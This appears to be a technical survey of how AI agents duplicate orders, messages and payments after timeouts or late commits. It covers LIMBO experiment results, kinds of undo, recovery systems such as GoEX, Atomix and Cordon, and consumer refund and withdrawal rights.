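LIMBO's agents could ask a simulated on-call operator whether a request had succeeded. The operator could see the true outcome of every request that had returned an error, and answered after 15 simulated minutes. The agents' standard instructions didn't encourage asking. They said the user was unavailable and agents should contact the operator only if they needed someone to intervene.

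Even so, frontier models usually asked a person about posts on X, the only ones they couldn't look up. The table compares these posts with other non-idempotent actions that accept no idempotency key. It covers faults where the action had already taken effect or was about to.

| Available lookup | What frontier models usually did | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Asked the operator (87%) | 13% |
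| Always up to date | Checked for themselves (96%) | 28% |
| Possibly out of date | Checked for themselves (89%) | 31% |

A lookup that returned nothing did more harm than having no lookup, because the models treated the empty result as proof that the first action had failed and so did not ask a person.

Most of the 28% must come from late commits, since lookups usually resolved the other faults in this group. If a lookup finds nothing and the agent doesn't know how long a request can stay pending, it should ask a person, as GPT-6 Astra did about its LinkedIn post.

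A real person may be less helpful than LIMBO's operator. A customer who opens the shop's order history ten seconds after the click will see the same empty page as the agent. The customer can phone the shop, but whoever answers may not be able to see pending orders either.

Waiting for the operator to reply gave late requests time to finish. With the fixed 90-second delay, the action took effect long before the reply. With the varying delays, about 38% of requests were still pending after 15 minutes. Someone who could see only completed actions would have seen no sign of those requests and might have told the agent to try again.

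### When a safety check discourages asking

Li's guard, a wrapper described as checking before any identical retry, made GPT-6 Sol less likely to ask for help, but that explains only part of the rise in duplicates. On late commits, requests for help fell by 9 percentage points (from 12% to 3%), while duplicates rose by 21 (from 50% to 71%). GPT-6 Sol checked and then retried in 88% of episodes with the guard, up from 59% without it, so it must also have used other responses, such as leaving the action alone, less often.

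Late-commit duplicates rose from 61% to 68% across the four models that Li tested with the guard, and GPT-6 Sol accounts for roughly three quarters of that rise. In a separate test on the two models that the guard helped most, removing the guard's messages to the model left the duplicate rate at 36%. Li recommends that such a guard either attach keys silently or tell the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

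Advice in the prompt may have had a similar effect. Li added five sentences telling the agents to check before repeating an action, and to ask a human or report the uncertainty if they couldn't confirm what had happened. Yet the average operator time fell from 0.6 to 0.3 minutes per episode. Perhaps the agents checked as advised and took an empty result as confirmation that the action hadn't happened, so they never asked.

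### When nobody answers

Waiting for a person can take much longer than the task itself. LIMBO's agents needed an average of 1.7 simulated minutes per episode, so a single 15-minute wait is almost nine times as long. An agent can use some of that time for steps that don't depend on the answer. It could order the customer's other household items while the lamp order is unresolved, but it shouldn't yet email a summary saying that one lamp is on its way.

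Li also tested an operator who never replied. The duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered. With the guard, it was 34% in both cases. Silence therefore didn't raise the duplicate rate, but this is weak evidence about how agents handle an unanswered question, because they seldom asked one. They did so in only 6% of the episodes with the guard.

The duplicate rate also doesn't measure whether the agents finished their tasks. A post that really failed stays unpublished if nobody answers the agent's question and the agent never retries.

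## Can a duplicate be undone?

A duplicate lamp order is easy to reverse if someone cancels it before the shop packs the lamp. A duplicate email stays with its recipient whatever the sender does next. People use the word "undo" for three different things:

- A delay holds the action back for a while. A mail program that waits 30 seconds before sending can still discard the message during that time.
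- A restoration puts an earlier state back, for example by replacing an edited file with a saved copy.
- A compensating action offsets an effect that has already happened, as a refund does for a charge.

Only a delay can prevent a duplicate. The other two come after the second action has taken effect.

### Which actions allow which kind of undo

| Action | Delay | Restoration | Compensating action |
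|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an order | Until the order goes to the shop | No | Cancel the order or return the goods |
| Sending a message | Usually for some seconds | No | Send a correction or an apology |
| Making a payment | Until the payment goes out | No | Refund the payment |
| Deploying software | Until the new version goes live | The old version, but not always the data that changed in the meantime | Repair the data and tell the users |
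| Running a shell command | If the command first runs on a copy of the files | Files with a saved copy, but nothing the command sent over the network | Depends on the command |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A payment fails the second condition because the money is now in someone else's account, and a delivered email fails the third.

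Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that do more than read, they labelled 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. These draft labels may be too optimistic. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and gave 67 a stricter rating than the draft and only six a milder one. The 148 included all 31 tools labelled restorable in the draft, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating.

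Restoring a file can also destroy someone else's work. In one experiment, another person changed a file after the agent had edited it, and restoring the saved copy erased both changes. Merging the versions kept the other person's change if it was in a different paragraph, but someone still had to decide what to do with overlapping changes. Similarly, if the agent created a database table and a colleague has since added a row, deleting the table removes the colleague's row too.

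Whether restoring a backup can fix a duplicate depends on when the backup was made. Suppose an agent adds a row to a database, gets a timeout and adds the row again. Restoring a backup from before the first attempt removes both rows, including the one the customer wanted. The agent needs a backup made between the two attempts, or it has to find and delete just one of the rows.

Agents that operate a screen may have to undo several kinds of action at once. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for such agents in which a dialog previews the steps that "undo" would reverse and marks the effects it can't. Without that warning, a customer who presses "undo" after the agent has placed an order and sent an email might assume that both have been reversed.

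### Someone has to notice the duplicate first

Suppose a mail program holds every outgoing message for 30 seconds. An agent sends a release announcement, sees no acknowledgement, and sends it again 20 seconds later. The first copy goes out at 30 seconds and the second at 50. A person who saw both copies waiting could delete one, but the agent has treated the first attempt as a failure, so it has no reason to cancel the second.

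Checking the Sent folder would reveal the first copy too late to stop the second. If the folder lags by two minutes, as in LIMBO, the first copy appears there at 150 seconds, 100 seconds after the second has gone out. To stop the second copy this way, the program would have to hold it for at least 130 seconds. Comparing the messages waiting in the outbox could catch the duplicate much sooner, because both copies are there from 20 to 30 seconds. But the program would need to recognise them as the same announcement even if the agent had changed the wording.

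After a redelivery, the agent probably won't report the second copy, so someone else has to find it, perhaps an email recipient or a customer reading a bank statement. By then it is too late to use "undo send" on an email, but a payment can usually still be refunded. A duplicate payment can therefore be easier to correct than a duplicate email, though neither can be fully undone.

In the desktop tests of *Lost in Recovery*, agents also rarely returned to an earlier state on their own after an error. They succeeded more than ten times as often with a separate recovery step that received a picture of the state to restore. But an agent that doesn't know it has ordered twice can't request this step, and restoring an earlier screen wouldn't cancel the duplicate order at the shop.

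### Cancelling an order that doesn't exist yet

A cancellation, like a lookup, can fail if the original action commits late. Suppose an agent orders a lamp through an API under its own reference, A, and the request times out. To be safe, the agent cancels A before ordering again, but the first order may still commit after the cancellation.

| Time | What the agent does | What happens at the shop |
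|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends order A | The order waits in a queue |
| 10 s | Sees a timeout | The order is still waiting |
| 20 s | Asks the shop to cancel A | The shop finds no order A and replies "not found" |
| 30 s | Sends order B | The shop records B |
| 90 s | Works on its next task | The shop records A |

The customer gets two lamps. Like an empty lookup, the shop's reply was accurate but didn't rule out a later order.

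The shop can prevent this by recording that the customer has cancelled A and rejecting the order when it comes out of the queue. This works only if A carries an identifier from the start, which an idempotency key also requires. If the customer still wants the lamp, the agent could then resend A under the same key without needing to cancel anything. A saved cancellation is more useful when the customer no longer wants a lamp.

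Cancelling a duplicate can also go wrong. Suppose the agent notices both orders after two minutes and asks the shop to cancel "the latest lamp order". The shop cancels A, which it recorded last, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent repeats the request. B is now the latest lamp order, so the shop cancels it too, and the customer gets no lamp. Cancelling A by its number would have been idempotent, so repeating the request would have done no harm.

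### Refunds can be duplicated or hit the wrong charge

Whether a refund is safe to repeat depends on the service. In LIMBO, refunding the same charge again has no further effect, so Li's experiments don't show how often agents would duplicate a refund elsewhere. A service that allows partial refunds may accept the same refund twice. If an agent refunds $10 of a $40 charge, gets a timeout and tries again, the customer may receive $20.

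Sending money back as a new payment is even riskier. Suppose Alex, the coworker who received $400 instead of $200, asks an agent to return the extra $200. If the acknowledgement gets lost and the agent pays again, Alex will have sent back the full $400. A refund needs its own idempotency key because it is a new payment rather than a retry of the original.

The agent must also refund the right charge. In one LIMBO task, the agent must refund a duplicate charge and keep the original, and Li's grader counts a refund of the original as damage. If the amounts match, the customer's balance would be the same either way, but the original charge may be the one linked to the invoice. If the agent refunds that charge, the company could treat the invoice as unpaid and ask the customer to pay it again.

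Two attempts to fix the same duplicate can also conflict. If the customer disputes a charge with the bank while the agent asks the shop for a refund, the bank and the shop may both return the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem for agents that work at the same time, because reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

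### GoEX: act first, undo later

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for building undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a proposed action in advance, so the agent should act first, as long as the user can reverse the action or has limited the possible damage.

To undo a request to an online service, GoEX looks in a table for a matching reverse request. If there is none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to work, since the model may get a new reverse request wrong the first time. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves.

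Even an obvious reverse request can be wrong. Patil and colleagues point out that a request to delete a Slack message, the apparent reverse of sending one, may also specify how many messages to remove. If an agent has posted an announcement twice, deleting two messages instead of one would remove the announcement altogether.

GoEX can offer firmer guarantees for databases and files. It can keep a database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the changes, though this slows the database down and can make other users wait. For files, it uses the version-control system Git, which can restore only files inside the folder it tracks.

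GoEX can't take back an email once any delay before sending has passed, or reverse a request to a service that offers no way to undo it. For such actions it relies on limiting the agent's access, for example by giving it the password for Slack but not for the bank. That does little to prevent duplicates, because a second Slack message needs only the same permission as the first. The paper presents a design and doesn't test how often the reversals succeed.

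### Atomix: hold back what can't be reversed

Later systems use more methods from databases, especially the saga, which dates from 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares these actions when it plans a job, while STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions that a separate "Undo Agent" can reverse. A duplicate payment that returns "success" probably wouldn't trigger a reversal in either system, since nothing appears to have failed.

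*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with delays. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later. It holds the email, tells the agent it is queued, and sends it only when the whole booking is ready and no earlier work on the same reservations is pending. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email.

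Atomix was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a 30% chance of a fault on every tool call. A run counted as clean if the agent completed the task without duplicates, leftover effects or failed compensation. A separate test consisted of 500 trials in which no email or web notification was supposed to go out.

| Method | Clean runs | Unwanted messages sent |
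|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Saved progress, replayed after a fault | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Compensation alone | 7% | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 of 500 |

With only 30 runs per method, the four-point gap between Atomix and saved progress isn't evidence of a difference. They differ clearly in the message test, because replaying saved progress can send a message again, while Atomix hasn't sent it yet. Every method delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything.

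The result depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the messages a label other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted ones went out. Two other methods also sent none, but only after the researchers had written about 30 to 50 lines of code for the messaging tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Two further tests on τ-bench, with a 10% fault rate, are more relevant to duplicates. When every fault was a lost acknowledgement or something similar, 63% of runs with Atomix were clean, compared with 30% without protection. When every fault was a redelivery, Atomix showed no benefit, with 67% of runs clean compared with 73% without protection. But in a synthetic test with more frequent redelivery, every run with Atomix was clean, compared with 12% without protection. Mohammadi and colleagues credit idempotency keys, not undo, for handling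 redelivery.

They also ran Atomix on websites and desktop programs. At the 30% fault rate, 57% of the web runs and 37% of the desktop runs were clean, compared with 3% and 0% without protection. Saved progress again did about as well as Atomix. These are among the few results for agents that work through a screen, but they come from ten web tasks and seven desktop tasks. The clean rate also doesn't show how many failures were duplicates.

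Atomix has no general way to reverse a click on a web page. It also builds the key for a web action partly from a counter that increases with each call, so a second click on "Place order" would presumably get a new key and count as a new action.

Atomix can't undo an email, a bank transfer or a physical action once it has been released. It can cancel a hotel room but not recover the cancellation fee, and the hotel may already have turned another guest away. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail permanently. Atomix then records what went out and leaves the rest to a person.

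Holding an action also delays whatever depends on its result. In LIMBO's release task, the agent has to put a link to the post in the ticket. That link doesn't exist until the post goes out, so the agent can't finish the ticket while the software is holding the post.

### Why rewinding the agent can cause a duplicate

The 200 messages sent by the replay method point to a wider danger: an agent rewound to a state from before its lamp order may buy the lamp again, just as it might when a summary omits the order. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, describes the same failure after restarts. It found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback.

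*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its working files together but keeps a memory of the abandoned attempts. According to Li, it treats calls to outside services as irreversible and takes their results from its log when it replays a run. The lamp order would then stay in the agent's history, and the agent would see the shop's earlier response instead of placing another order. This works only for calls whose results reached the log.

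### Cordon: work on a copy and keep messages in an outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of a whole task until it ends. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the files, the waiting messages and the information that went into them. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages, or discards everything.

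The check can catch problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log, and post the summary to a chat channel, leaking the password even though each step looks normal.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with risks of this kind, including leaks, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. A plain agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. None of these risks was a duplicate, so the result doesn't show that Cordon would recognise a second lamp order as unwanted. The researchers also built the workflows to contain exactly the kind of risk that Cordon checks for.

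Tests of restoring files apply more easily to a repeated shell command. Chen and colleagues ran five scripted failures three times each. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left nothing behind, and let the work continue in all 15 trials. Two ordinary Git commands typically left 73 differences, mostly because Git doesn't remove new files that it isn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command removed those files, but three trials still failed because Git hadn't restored the file permissions.

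Cordon can't reverse a message, a payment or any other outside request after releasing it. It also can't hold back actions by plug-ins that it doesn't support. If Cordon crashes while sending something from the outbox, it resends it only if an idempotency key gives evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the matter for someone to investigate. This avoids a duplicate, but the action may never be carried out.

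### Refund, dispute and withdrawal rights

Customers can sometimes undo a duplicate charge without relying on the agent. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets them dispute a billing error on a credit card, such as two charges for one order. They have to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Customers can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets a separate procedure for debit card errors.

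These rules work better for one order charged twice than for two separate orders. If the agent clicked twice and the shop shipped two lamps, the statement correctly lists two purchases. The card issuer may well see no billing error, in which case the customer depends on the shop's return policy.

In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so a customer who receives a duplicate usually doesn't have to show that anything went wrong. Since 19 June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function where this right applies. The customer uses it to identify the contract and confirm the withdrawal, and the seller must send an acknowledgement with the date and time. The customer often has to pay for return shipping.

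The right of withdrawal has exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel rooms booked for particular dates. A customer whose agent has booked the same room twice therefore depends on the hotel's cancellation terms. An agent that uses the withdrawal function also has to withdraw only from the duplicate order, since withdrawing from both would leave the customer without a lamp.

Who pays is less clear when the agent itself made the mistake. Kiplinger's November 2026 article *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says banks treat an agent's purchase as authorised, much as if the customer had lent someone a credit card. Its only expert is Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-security company Nametag, and it cites no law or court ruling. It names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases, but doesn't say whether that protection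 covers a correct purchase made twice.

Painter recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance and turning on real-time alerts. A low balance limits the total loss but may still cover a second lamp. Alerts are probably more useful against a single duplicate, because a customer who gets two notifications for the same amount within a minute may still have time to cancel one order.
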